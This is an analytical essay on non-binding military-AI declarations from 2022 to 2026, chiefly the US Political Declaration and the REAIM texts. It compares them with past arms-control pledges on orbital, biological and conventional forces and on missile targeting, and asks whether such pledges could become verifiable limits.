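# Non-binding declarations on military AI, 2022–2026, and whether they could become verifiable limits

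## What a non-binding declaration is and what a verifiable limit requires

A non-binding declaration on military AI is a public statement in which governments say how their armed forces should use artificial intelligence, without taking on any obligation under international law. Three such initiatives matter most. The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023. It sets out ten measures, including testing, training and senior oversight, and 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have each produced a text of principles. More than 50 states supported the "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023, more than 60 supported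 the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, and 40 supported "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña in February 2026, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

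None of these texts gives one government a way to find out whether another is keeping its word. They would need one to become verifiable limits, and turning them into treaties would not necessarily provide it, since a pledge can gain legal force and still have no inspectors. States can also allow inspections under a pledge that is not legally binding.

### What the statements are about

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system sorts data or recommends an action to a commander, who decides whether to follow the advice; the system does not release weapons itself. The Political Declaration covers both and much more. In their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Pentagon advisers Steene and Jenks (2023), one of whom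 worked on the declaration, interpret the declaration's phrase "military AI capabilities" to include payroll, recruitment and promotion software as well as weapons and intelligence processing.

With a human "in the loop", the system waits until somebody approves the action. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while somebody watches and can halt it. In practice, the difference can be very small. An operator who approves every recommendation within a few seconds is formally in the loop, but may be showing what the Declaration calls automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without really examining it. Human control therefore requires a person who is not only at the right point in the procedure but also able to understand what the system is doing, decide, and stop it. The official texts use their own wording, which is often looser.

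Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to receive warning of an attack and to decide on, order and carry out nuclear use. The Biden–Xi sentence covers only the decision. Software could filter the radar and satellite warnings, estimate the minutes remaining and rank the possible responses, and a president who picked one from the list would arguably still be complying with it.

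### A promise without a legal obligation

A treaty and a political declaration may deal with the same subject in much the same language, but they differ in intention. Schachter (1977) wrote in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* that international lawyers generally agree that an agreement between states is legally binding only if they intend it to be. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell whether an agreement is binding. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented five provisional conclusions that June in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. They define a non-binding agreement as a written one that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient"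 to show the participants' intention, though other provisions can contradict it. A label such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle whether an agreement is binding.

Governments also use vocabulary to signal whether they intend a text to be binding. The United States said in a submission to the Commission that it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. The Political Declaration follows this convention. It lists ten measures that states "should" take and closes with commitments that the endorsing states "will" carry out. The US government describes the whole document as non-legally binding guidelines.

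The Biden–Xi affirmation may not count even as a non-binding agreement under the drafting committee's definition, because the definition covers only written agreements and the two governments issued separate summaries of their meeting. The sentence comes from the American summary. Beijing's echoed the point, according to the newspaper Dawn.

A state that endorses such a text owes nothing that another state could enforce in law. Schachter found no case in which governments had treated non-performance as a ground for reparations or legal sanctions, but he added that this doesn't leave a state free to act as if it had promised nothing. Inside the government, the commitment works as an instruction to officials, who should change national practice where it falls short. Between governments, it gives each participant standing to complain about the others' conduct, even on matters that had until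 then been purely domestic. Such promises can last. Under a "gentlemen's agreement" of 1908, Japan restricted the emigration of labourers to the United States. The agreement probably bound neither government, but both observed it for nearly two decades, until Congress passed an immigration law that broke it.

The standing to complain matters most for military AI, but it is of little use to a state that cannot see what the other state is doing. American officials could count Japanese emigrants as they arrived in port, but it is much harder to learn whether a foreign army has trained its officers to distrust a targeting program.

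Governments choose the non-binding form largely because it is quick and flexible. An American president can enter into a non-binding instrument without approval from Congress. US law requires only that the executive send the more significant ones to Congress afterwards and, with some exceptions, publish them. Other governments seem to value this flexibility too. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, records that most of the delegations that discussed the subject at the UN in 2024 remarked on the growing number of such texts, and many of them asked the Commission to preserve that flexibility. A non-binding text can also be a first step that sets out the expected terms of a later agreement, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes, and Schachter argued that governments can often agree on one when a treaty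 is not achievable. The drawback is that governments can leave as easily as they join, and a new US president can drop a predecessor's commitment without approval from Congress.

### Two separate scales

How binding a commitment is and how well it can be verified are separate questions. Verification comes in degrees, depending on the means. National technical means are a state's own instruments for watching from a distance, mainly satellites. On-site inspections send foreign officials into the base or factory. *After New START* (2026), an article on the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, notes that satellites alone give less confidence than inspections do. Confidence-building measures are milder still. They are exchanges of information, notifications and visits that reduce suspicion without limiting anyone's forces.

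All four combinations of the two scales have existed.

| | Unverified | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding | Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Vienna Document (2011 version) |
| Legally binding | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (2002) | New START, in force 2011–2026, while inspections ran |

The Vienna Document shows that an agreement can be verified without being a treaty, a combination people tend to think impossible. It is a set of confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and it is "politically binding" but not legally binding. *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025) lists inspections, evaluation visits, the observation of exercises and annual exchanges of information among its provisions. Germany has a military verification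 centre to carry them out. The visits mostly check whether a government has told the truth about its forces and exercises, so they are weaker evidence that states would allow the same access to verify a non-binding *limit* on forces.

The 2002 treaty is the opposite case. It obliged the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to at most 2,200 each, but it contained no new verification provisions, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* points out. It is not a pure example of a binding limit without verification, because inspections under an older treaty continued until 2009.

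Recent experience suggests that legal force does not reliably protect verification, even after states have agreed to it. Russia stopped implementing the non-binding Vienna Document for good in March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A year later it suspended its participation in the binding New START treaty while promising to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. The limits were still legally binding, but Russia no longer accepted inspectors. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty's end if Washington did the same, which would have made them a non-binding promise that the United States could check mainly by satellite. The two governments did not agree to this, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Two cases involving one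 state and one war can't show that legal form never matters, but they do show that it was not enough to keep inspectors in Russia.

### Five conditions for a limit that others can check

A verifiable limit is a restriction precise enough that other states can find out, by agreed means or by their own, whether a government is keeping it. It needs:

1. a defined object, so that everyone knows which things or acts the rule covers;
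2. a clear line between compliance and breach;
3. something observable that differs from one side of that line to the other;
4. a means of observing it that the states concerned accept;
5. the participation of the states whose restraint matters.

A verifiable limit doesn't require legal force. Legal force may make a state slower to abandon a commitment, but it doesn't help others see what that state is doing.

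New START's ceiling on launchers met all five requirements while the treaty worked. It covered launchers for intercontinental missiles, launchers for submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons, all of which the text defined in detail. Each side could have 800 of these, deployed or not, so an 801st would have been a breach. (A second ceiling allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers.) Silos, submarines and bombers are large, and a state that builds more of them usually leaves traces that satellites can detect. The treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet. It also provided for short-notice inspections at nuclear bases and regular exchanges of data. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* gives the number of inspections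 as 18 a year and reports that, according to US officials, both sides had met the limits by 2018. The treaty's two parties were the two states that the ceiling was meant to restrain.

Warheads gave the negotiators more trouble. A satellite cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, so inspectors had to be able to pick a missile at short notice and count them. For bombers, the two sides agreed to count each one as a single warhead, a rule that the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes as arbitrary. The treaty did not track or limit warheads once they had left a deployed launcher. The negotiators gave up some realism to get a limit that both sides could apply, and they based it on what inspectors could count. A limit on military AI would probably need similar compromises.

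The Political Declaration's promise to use AI "responsibly" covers any military AI capability, from missile guidance to payroll. The line between keeping and breaking that promise is a matter of judgement. Testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", and Steene and Jenks explain that the rigour should rise with the consequences of failure. That is sensible advice for a programme manager, but it leaves each government to decide whether it has done enough. Other states cannot tell how well a drone's software was tested by observing the drone from above.

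The test records would differ, and in principle that difference could be observed. But the Declaration calls only for a state's own "relevant defense personnel" to be able to audit how its systems were developed, and the commentary states explicitly that the paragraph isn't meant to open those records to outsiders. Participation is a problem for the REAIM texts too. RSIS reports that neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text.

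The Declaration's wording fits its sponsors' aim, which was to describe good practice, and Steene and Jenks call it only a first step. Rewriting the same sentences as a treaty would not make them easier to verify, since a legal duty to test "appropriately" is no easier to check than a political one. The Biden–Xi sentence does better on the first condition because it names a single kind of decision. It has difficulty meeting the third, since an outside observer might be unable to tell whether a person or software had ordered a launch.

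## Four earlier pledges and what became of them, 1963–1998

Between 1963 and 1998, governments made non-binding promises about nuclear weapons in orbit, biological weapons, military exercises and the aiming of missiles. The promises about orbital and biological weapons led to treaties without working inspection. The promise about military exercises gained inspectors four years before it led to a treaty, and the promise about aiming missiles led to neither inspection nor a treaty.

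These four cases can suggest why a pledge advances or stalls, but they can't establish a success rate, and a different selection would lead to different conclusions. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958. The Soviet Union abandoned it in August 1961, but the three countries still signed a binding partial ban two years later (Office of the Historian, *Summary of Print Volume VII*).

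### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In 1957 Western governments began proposing controls on military uses of space, to be verified by inspection. The Soviet Union refused to discuss space unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad, according to *Outer Space Treaty*, a short history by the Federation of American Scientists. In May 1962 President John F. Kennedy set up a committee of officials to find a negotiating position. It advised him to oppose a separate ban on orbiting bombs because the proposal under discussion did not provide for inspectors. But the Pentagon did not want inspectors. Porteous (2025) explains in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that defence officials feared that foreigners allowed near American spacecraft would learn about the new spy satellites, whose managing agency was itself secret.

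Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every field. He wanted his officials to consider a declaratory ban on orbital weapons, in which each side would state its intentions and watch the other with its own instruments. According to *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that such a ban would give the Soviets time to build an orbital weapon in secret. Kennedy overruled them in October 1962, but the Soviets rejected the proposal.

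A year later they changed their minds. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the test ban had shown that they could reach an agreement. The Soviet Union had also begun to benefit from its own spy satellites, so it no longer had much reason to attack American ones. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection, according to Porteous. Garthoff replied that Washington would not ask for it. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko soon publicly proposed a ban.

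The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records how American officials debated the form of the promise and settled its scope before anyone made it. Kennedy preferred a General Assembly resolution because it would avoid trouble with Congress. Secretary of State Dean Rusk described this as starting at the bottom of a ladder of obligations, with no decision yet on how far to climb. The Joint Chiefs' representative wanted the resolution to mention only "weapons of mass destruction", which might have left room for small nuclear weapons in orbit. Rusk insisted that the phrase had to cover every nuclear weapon, and that the United States should stay out of the arrangement if it could not say so.

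The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), without a vote on 17 October 1963. The Assembly welcomed the two powers' expressions of intent and called upon all states "to refrain from placing in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". The request also covered other weapons of mass destruction, and the Moon and other celestial bodies.

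Restraint required little sacrifice, because American analysts had doubted since the 1940s that satellites would make good bombers. In September 1962 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that orbiting such weapons was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. Buono also gives weight to public opinion, which the Starfish Prime test of July 1962 had turned against nuclear explosions in space. In that test the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaging or destroying eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit.

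The Outer Space Treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967. Its Article IV made the 1963 request a legal duty in almost the same words, but the means of checking compliance hardly changed. Article XII allows visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies on a reciprocal basis, while the treaty gives no similar right to inspect satellites in Earth orbit, where a bomb would most likely be. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*.

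In early 1967, American officials were confident that they could detect a satellite's launch and track it afterwards, but they knew that a disguised nuclear weapon might be impossible to tell from any other payload. The year before, the Joint Chiefs had said they accepted the treaty but complained that the country had no way to verify the presence of such weapons. Planners considered nuclear detectors for a satellite inspector called Program 922, but it never flew a test mission. The administration answered that a single bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, and that a force large enough to do so would need many satellites and much supporting activity, which would be hard to hide.

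This was a reasonable argument in the 1960s. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said at the October 1963 meeting that 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. While there were few satellites, their number could indicate what they carried. Porteous counts more than 48,600 tracked objects in space today, so a large number is no longer a warning sign.

A dispute over what counted as a breach arose within a month. On 3 November 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had been testing a "fractional orbital bombardment system", a missile that would enter an orbital path, approach the United States from the south and brake before completing a circuit. He argued that the tests did not violate the treaty because they carried no warhead, the vehicle came down before a full orbit, and the treaty allowed development. Some State Department officials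 disagreed, since nothing in the text limits the treaty to complete orbits. The department later took an even more lenient view than McNamara's, under which a test with a real warhead would also have been acceptable. The Space Review attributes this largely to the administration's desire for Soviet help in completing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If so, better sensors would not have settled the dispute, because both sides knew roughly what had flown.

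The Soviets eventually gave up the system, and Buono reports that they never used it to put a warhead in orbit. But in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that would breach the treaty. President Putin denied it, and other governments had no procedure to establish who was right. GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) describes a meeting of specialists in Geneva that May. Several thought an inspector satellite with a gamma-ray detector could examine another satellite's payload without its owner's cooperation, though an uninvited approach could cause a crisis. Participants widely regarded reopening the treaty as politically unrealistic.

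### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare for the United States. He confined American research to defensive work such as immunisation and asked the Pentagon for a plan to dispose of existing stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. He asked for nothing in return. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. American research also risked showing poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

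Britain had proposed a separate biological treaty that July, while the Soviet Union wanted a single ban on chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, less than six years after Nixon's statement. Negotiators moved this quickly partly because they left out inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

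Inspection would have been difficult in any case. The convention bans agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and purpose is hard for an inspector to establish. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and a laboratory that has destroyed its stock needs only a small culture to start again. Quantity helps a little, since tonnes of dried anthrax have no peaceful use, but an inspector would have to arrive while the stockpile was on site.

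The Soviet Union signed the convention, served as one of its three depositaries, and then enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials raised suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign government had the right to inspect the site. The best evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

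The United States destroyed its biological weapons under a policy that had no legal force when Nixon announced it, while the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The comparison is partly unfair, because the United States gave up weapons it did not much want. The Soviet military wanted them, and may have wanted them more after the United States ended its program.

Governments later tried to make compliance easier to check. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year, including on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. These reports are politically binding confidence-building measures, but in most years fewer than half the parties have sent one. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed in a joint statement to allow visits to one another's biological sites. Officials visited several non-military sites in 1993 and 1994,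 but the arrangement collapsed because the three countries could not agree on access to military ones.

A larger effort began in 1995, when the parties started negotiating a protocol with declarations of relevant facilities, routine visits and investigations on request. By spring 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages. On 25 July the American delegation rejected it. The delegation argued that the protocol would not make cheating much easier to detect, since a violator could work at an undeclared site or clean up a declared one, while honest countries would expose defence work and their drug companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that visits would be useful even without proving innocence, because they would make a large secret programme riskier and more expensive and give governments a lawful way to pursue existing suspicions. Neither side could point to a similar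 system that had run long enough to settle the argument. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the group did not resume its work. The parties did not set up a new working group, with verification on its agenda, until 2022.

### Military exercises in Europe

In the Helsinki Final Act, signed in August 1975, 35 states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance. Armies on exercise look much like armies preparing to invade, which was a serious matter in a divided Europe. Under the Act, notification "rests upon a voluntary basis", and inviting observers was also optional. On Soviet territory, notification covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of the European frontier.

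The promise was weak but still useful. In 1981 the Soviet Union gave notice of a very large exercise, Zapad-81, without stating how many troops would take part. The Reagan administration later listed the omission as a violation of a political commitment. It could do so because the Final Act set a troop threshold for giving notice, and because satellites and neighbours could see the troops, but the administration could not make the Soviets answer.

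The Stockholm Document of September 1986 lowered the number and sent people to check it.

| | Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Stockholm Document (1986) | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None ("politically binding") | Treaty |
| Threshold or limit | Notice of exercises above 25,000 troops | Notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Ceilings on five kinds of equipment |
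| Timing | 21 days ahead | 42 days ahead, plus a yearly calendar | Yearly exchange of data |
| Outside checks | Observers by voluntary invitation | Observers at exercises of 17,000 troops or more; up to three inspections a year in each state | Inspection quotas based on the number of declared units and sites |

Under the Stockholm Document, a government that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect. The other government had to reply within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four people within 36. The team then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. No state had to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. Within those limits, the inspected state could close off sensitive points but could not refuse the inspection. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

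A change in the Soviet leadership made this possible. Tanks and divisions had been just as visible in 1975, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce the cost of the confrontation. In August 1986 his chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, came to Stockholm and accepted on-site inspection, which Soviet governments had treated for decades as licensed spying.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe required states to reduce their forces as well as open them to inspection, whereas Stockholm had only let governments observe them. It allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact each to keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each state had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of its declared units and sites in the first 120 days,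 and 10 per cent a year during the three years of reductions. The quota was 20 per cent again for a 120-day check of the final levels, and 15 per cent a year after that. States eventually destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

Precise boundaries also encouraged workarounds. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. After other governments complained, Moscow promised in June 1991 to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons, but the promise was only politically binding. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty itself in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

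The Stockholm agreement gave officers practice in inspecting and being inspected, which probably made the 1990 treaty easier to negotiate. But Gorbachev's policy lay behind both agreements, and a government with his aims might have accepted the treaty without the earlier steps.

### Missiles without targets

In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May they would no longer aim their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Clinton and President Jiang Zemin made a similar announcement in Beijing on 27 June 1998. Neither promise was legally binding, and neither removed a missile from service.

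The armed forces made the change in software. A long-range missile follows a flight plan stored in its guidance system. The United States removed the wartime coordinates from some missiles and aimed others, including its Minuteman III missiles, at points in the open ocean. The wartime plans stayed on file. According to estimates published in the 1990s, reloading them would take from about ten seconds to a few minutes, much less than the roughly half hour a missile takes to fly between the two countries.

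The pledge was partly symbolic and partly meant to limit the damage from an accident, since a missile fired by mistake might fall into the sea. But Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied nuclear command systems, warned that a Russian missile launched without a new target would revert to its stored wartime one.

No one could check any of this from outside, because a missile aimed at Chicago looks exactly like one aimed at the Pacific. To see the difference, a foreign inspector would have to read the guidance computer or the launch-control system, which are among the last things a nuclear power would show a rival. Even an accurate reading would have been out of date almost at once. The Biden–Xi statement on human control has a similar problem, because it concerns what happens inside a command system.

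Analysts in the 1990s proposed steps that would have been slower to reverse, such as taking warheads off some missiles and storing them elsewhere. Inspectors could have counted the missiles without warheads, and putting the warheads back would have taken hours or days. Neither government included such steps in the promise, because they would have reduced its forces' readiness, while changing the targets required almost no sacrifice. The promise remains only a statement, which the five recognised nuclear powers repeated in January 2022.

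### Explanations that fit more than one case

Low military interest led to quick agreement but not to reliable compliance. American officers had little use for bombs in orbit or for anthrax, and treaties covered both within six years of a public promise. However, one government's lack of interest in a weapon is not evidence that its rival lacks interest too. The Soviet Union kept its biological programme because it saw a use for one, and the lack of inspections made keeping it less risky.

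The limits in Europe required something that could be counted, but the two sides made use of it only after a political change. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had negotiated over troop numbers in central Europe since 1973 and failed to agree even on how many soldiers the eastern side had. The later treaty limited equipment instead, and national troop ceilings went into a separate, non-binding act of 1992. Limiting equipment was sensible because tanks are harder to misreport than soldiers, but the two sides could have chosen to do so from the start.

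Russia after 1991 offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Yeltsin's government admitted inspectors to tank parks and army bases under the conventional forces treaty in the same years that visits to its biological sites broke down, so political goodwill alone cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that an inspector could finish counting tanks in an afternoon, whereas a visit to one laboratory could raise questions that only a visit to another laboratory would answer. Another is that the Russian military may have had more to hide in its laboratories. The two explanations are hard to separate.

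The secrets that an inspection could expose also seem to have mattered. American officials protected spy satellites in the 1960s and drug companies' secrets in 2001, and neither nuclear power offered to open its guidance computers to inspection. An officer who watches tanks cross a field, by contrast, learns comparatively little that the host needs to keep secret.

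## The Political Declaration on military AI, 2023–2024

Like President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, the Political Declaration began as one government's statement, but it mostly restated rules the Pentagon had already adopted and invited other countries to follow them. The State Department issued the text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), on 16 February 2023. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins spoke that day at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023).

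No other government publicly endorsed the declaration for more than eight months, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. During that time, American officials negotiated the wording with allies and partners. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states on 1 November. *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the revised text to 9 November. On 13 November the State Department published a list of endorsers and announced that implementation had begun.

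### Twelve practices become ten measures

The February version listed twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces. Ten of them have counterparts among the ten measures in the November version, which dropped the practice on nuclear weapons and moved the promise to continue discussions to a list of commitments at the end. Endorsing states still commit to "pursue continued discussions" under the November *Political Declaration*, although Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, writes that the revision abandoned this promise altogether. The revision did remove part of the promise, a sentence saying that the talks should also consider exports of military AI.

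| November 2023 measure | Who has to act | Change from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement the principles | Military organisations | Drops the duty to publish principles |
| B. Take steps to keep the use of AI lawful | The state | "Effective steps" become "appropriate steps"; adds a line on protecting civilians |
| C. Oversee high-consequence applications | Senior officials | Drops "all"; adds "effectively and appropriately" |
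| D. Minimise unintended bias | The state | "Deliberate steps" become "proactive steps" |
| E. Exercise appropriate care | "Relevant personnel" | Drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| F. Keep methods, data and documentation auditable | Developers, with "relevant defense personnel" as auditors | Adds transparency; specifies the auditors |
| G. Learn what the systems can and cannot do | People who use them or approve their use | Adds automation bias |
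| H. Give systems explicit, well-defined uses | Designers and engineers | None |
| I. Test throughout the life cycle | The state | Monitoring of self-learning systems becomes one possible method |
| J. Put safeguards against failure in place | The state | The ability to switch a system off becomes an example |

The nuclear practice deleted from the Declaration called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have extended the practice beyond the decision to early warning and the advice that reaches a president. The journal note describes the clause as the Declaration's one significant innovation, but the United States, Britain and France had already jointly made the same commitment in 2022.

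Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that many of the signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. He names none of these governments, and Steene and Jenks do not mention the deletion in their commentary, but his explanation is plausible. Austria, Ireland and Malta, all on the November list, belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Such governments could see a rule about how to decide on using nuclear weapons as accepting that someone may use them. The three nuclear powers that endorsed the Declaration had already made the same promise elsewhere, so the deletion did not release them from it. But it removed the clause from a text that Washington was inviting all the other nuclear powers to join.

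Depp considered the remaining changes either improvements or "exceedingly minor". Some strengthened the text by requiring transparency to defence personnel as well as auditability (measure F) and by mentioning automation bias for the first time (measure G).

Other changes between the February and November versions weakened the Declaration. Measure E lost the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and is that policy's main standard for human involvement in the use of force. Measure G still mentions "context-informed judgments", but only as something that training should make possible. Under the February version, states were supposed to build military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaved. The November version made this one example of a suitable safeguard, so a state could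 choose another. States also no longer had to publish their principles. Instead, they promised to make their commitment to the Declaration public and to release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out.

The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten November measures, compared with three of the ten February practices they replaced. The preamble also became looser, changing from practices that apply "across the life cycle" of a system to measures that apply "at relevant stages" of it. Some loosening was probably necessary to get dozens of governments to agree on one text.

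### What the measures leave to each state

Measure A is about armed forces as institutions. Steene and Jenks take it to mean that political endorsement is not enough and the military has to adopt and implement the measures.

Under measure B, each state chooses its own steps for keeping its use of AI lawful, with legal reviews given only as an example. Steene and Jenks suggest that procedures for reporting violations of the laws of war, or training in those laws, could also count, so a state that never reviewed a new system might still claim to comply. The "respective obligations" also differ between states, because they depend partly on which treaties each state has joined. The new line on protecting civilians only requires states to "consider" how AI might help.

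Measure C makes senior officials responsible for overseeing "high-consequence applications", but the text defines neither term. A government could decide that a colonel is senior enough, or that targeting software is not high-consequence because a commander approves every strike. The measure also does not extend past deployment. Steene and Jenks say other measures cover how forces use a system after that.

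The qualifiers in measure D are there for practical reasons. States should "minimize" bias because nobody can eliminate it completely, and the measure covers only unintended bias because some bias is deliberate. Steene and Jenks give the example of promotion software that favours air-defence specialists or people with language skills because the armed forces want to promote more of them.

Measure E applies to "relevant personnel" because different people build, deploy and use a system. Each state decides who they are and how much care is appropriate. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy on responsible AI, which the commentary quotes, combines care about risks with "enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs". That wording leaves a department plenty of room to favour speed. Measure F likewise lets each state decide which defence personnel should be able to examine the records.

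Measure G calls for training both the people who operate a system and the commanders who approve its use. They should "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations, but the measure does not specify a minimum course or a test of their understanding.

Measure H, under which military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, is the closest to a plain rule because it lacks the qualifier "appropriate". Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart said that this "sounds very basic", but that people get it wrong. She gave the example of lawyers who were fined after ChatGPT gave them briefs citing cases that did not exist (Breaking Defense, *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024). The state still defines each system's use, and could define it very broadly. That would be tempting with a general-purpose language model, which a staff officer can use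 for almost any task.

Under measure I, testing continues after a system enters service. This matters most for software that keeps learning, because a change could weaken a safety feature that passed the original tests. States should guard against this "through processes such as monitoring", and they decide how often to monitor.

Under measure J, safeguards should match the seriousness of a possible failure. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket that relies on software, rather than a person at a console, to monitor its flight and destroy it if necessary, because software reacts faster. This safeguard involves less human control, which is reasonable for a rocket but shows that the measure is mainly about preventing accidents.

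Vague qualifiers are hard to avoid in a document this broad, because no single testing standard would suit both payroll software and missiles. A text limited to weapons could have been stricter, but the drafters wanted the wider scope.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon issued a revised version of Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the declaration was launched in The Hague. The directive is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as an attack on the wrong target. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the armed forces field it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, said that several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of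 Staff have to approve the weapon both times. He called this "a huge bureaucratic lift", according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024).

Measure C is the clearest borrowing from the directive, which requires the American weapons it covers to pass two reviews. Steene and Jenks cite those reviews as an example of what the measure means in practice. The Declaration extends senior oversight from autonomous weapons to every high-consequence use of AI, but it doesn't say which officials must look at a system, when they must do so or what should persuade them to stop it. An endorsing state other than the United States could plausibly satisfy measure C with an annual briefing for a minister.

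Most of the other wording comes from elsewhere in the Pentagon. In February 2020, during the first Trump administration, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. Measures D to J follow them closely. NATO adopted similar principles in 2021, and the small change in measure D seems to reflect its influence. The February text had "deliberate steps", the phrase in the Pentagon's principle on bias, and the November text replaced it with "proactive steps", the phrase in NATO's. Depp thinks the new word stresses dealing with bias before it becomes apparent, but the negotiators may have preferred the wording that most of them had already accepted.

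### Who endorsed it, and who did not

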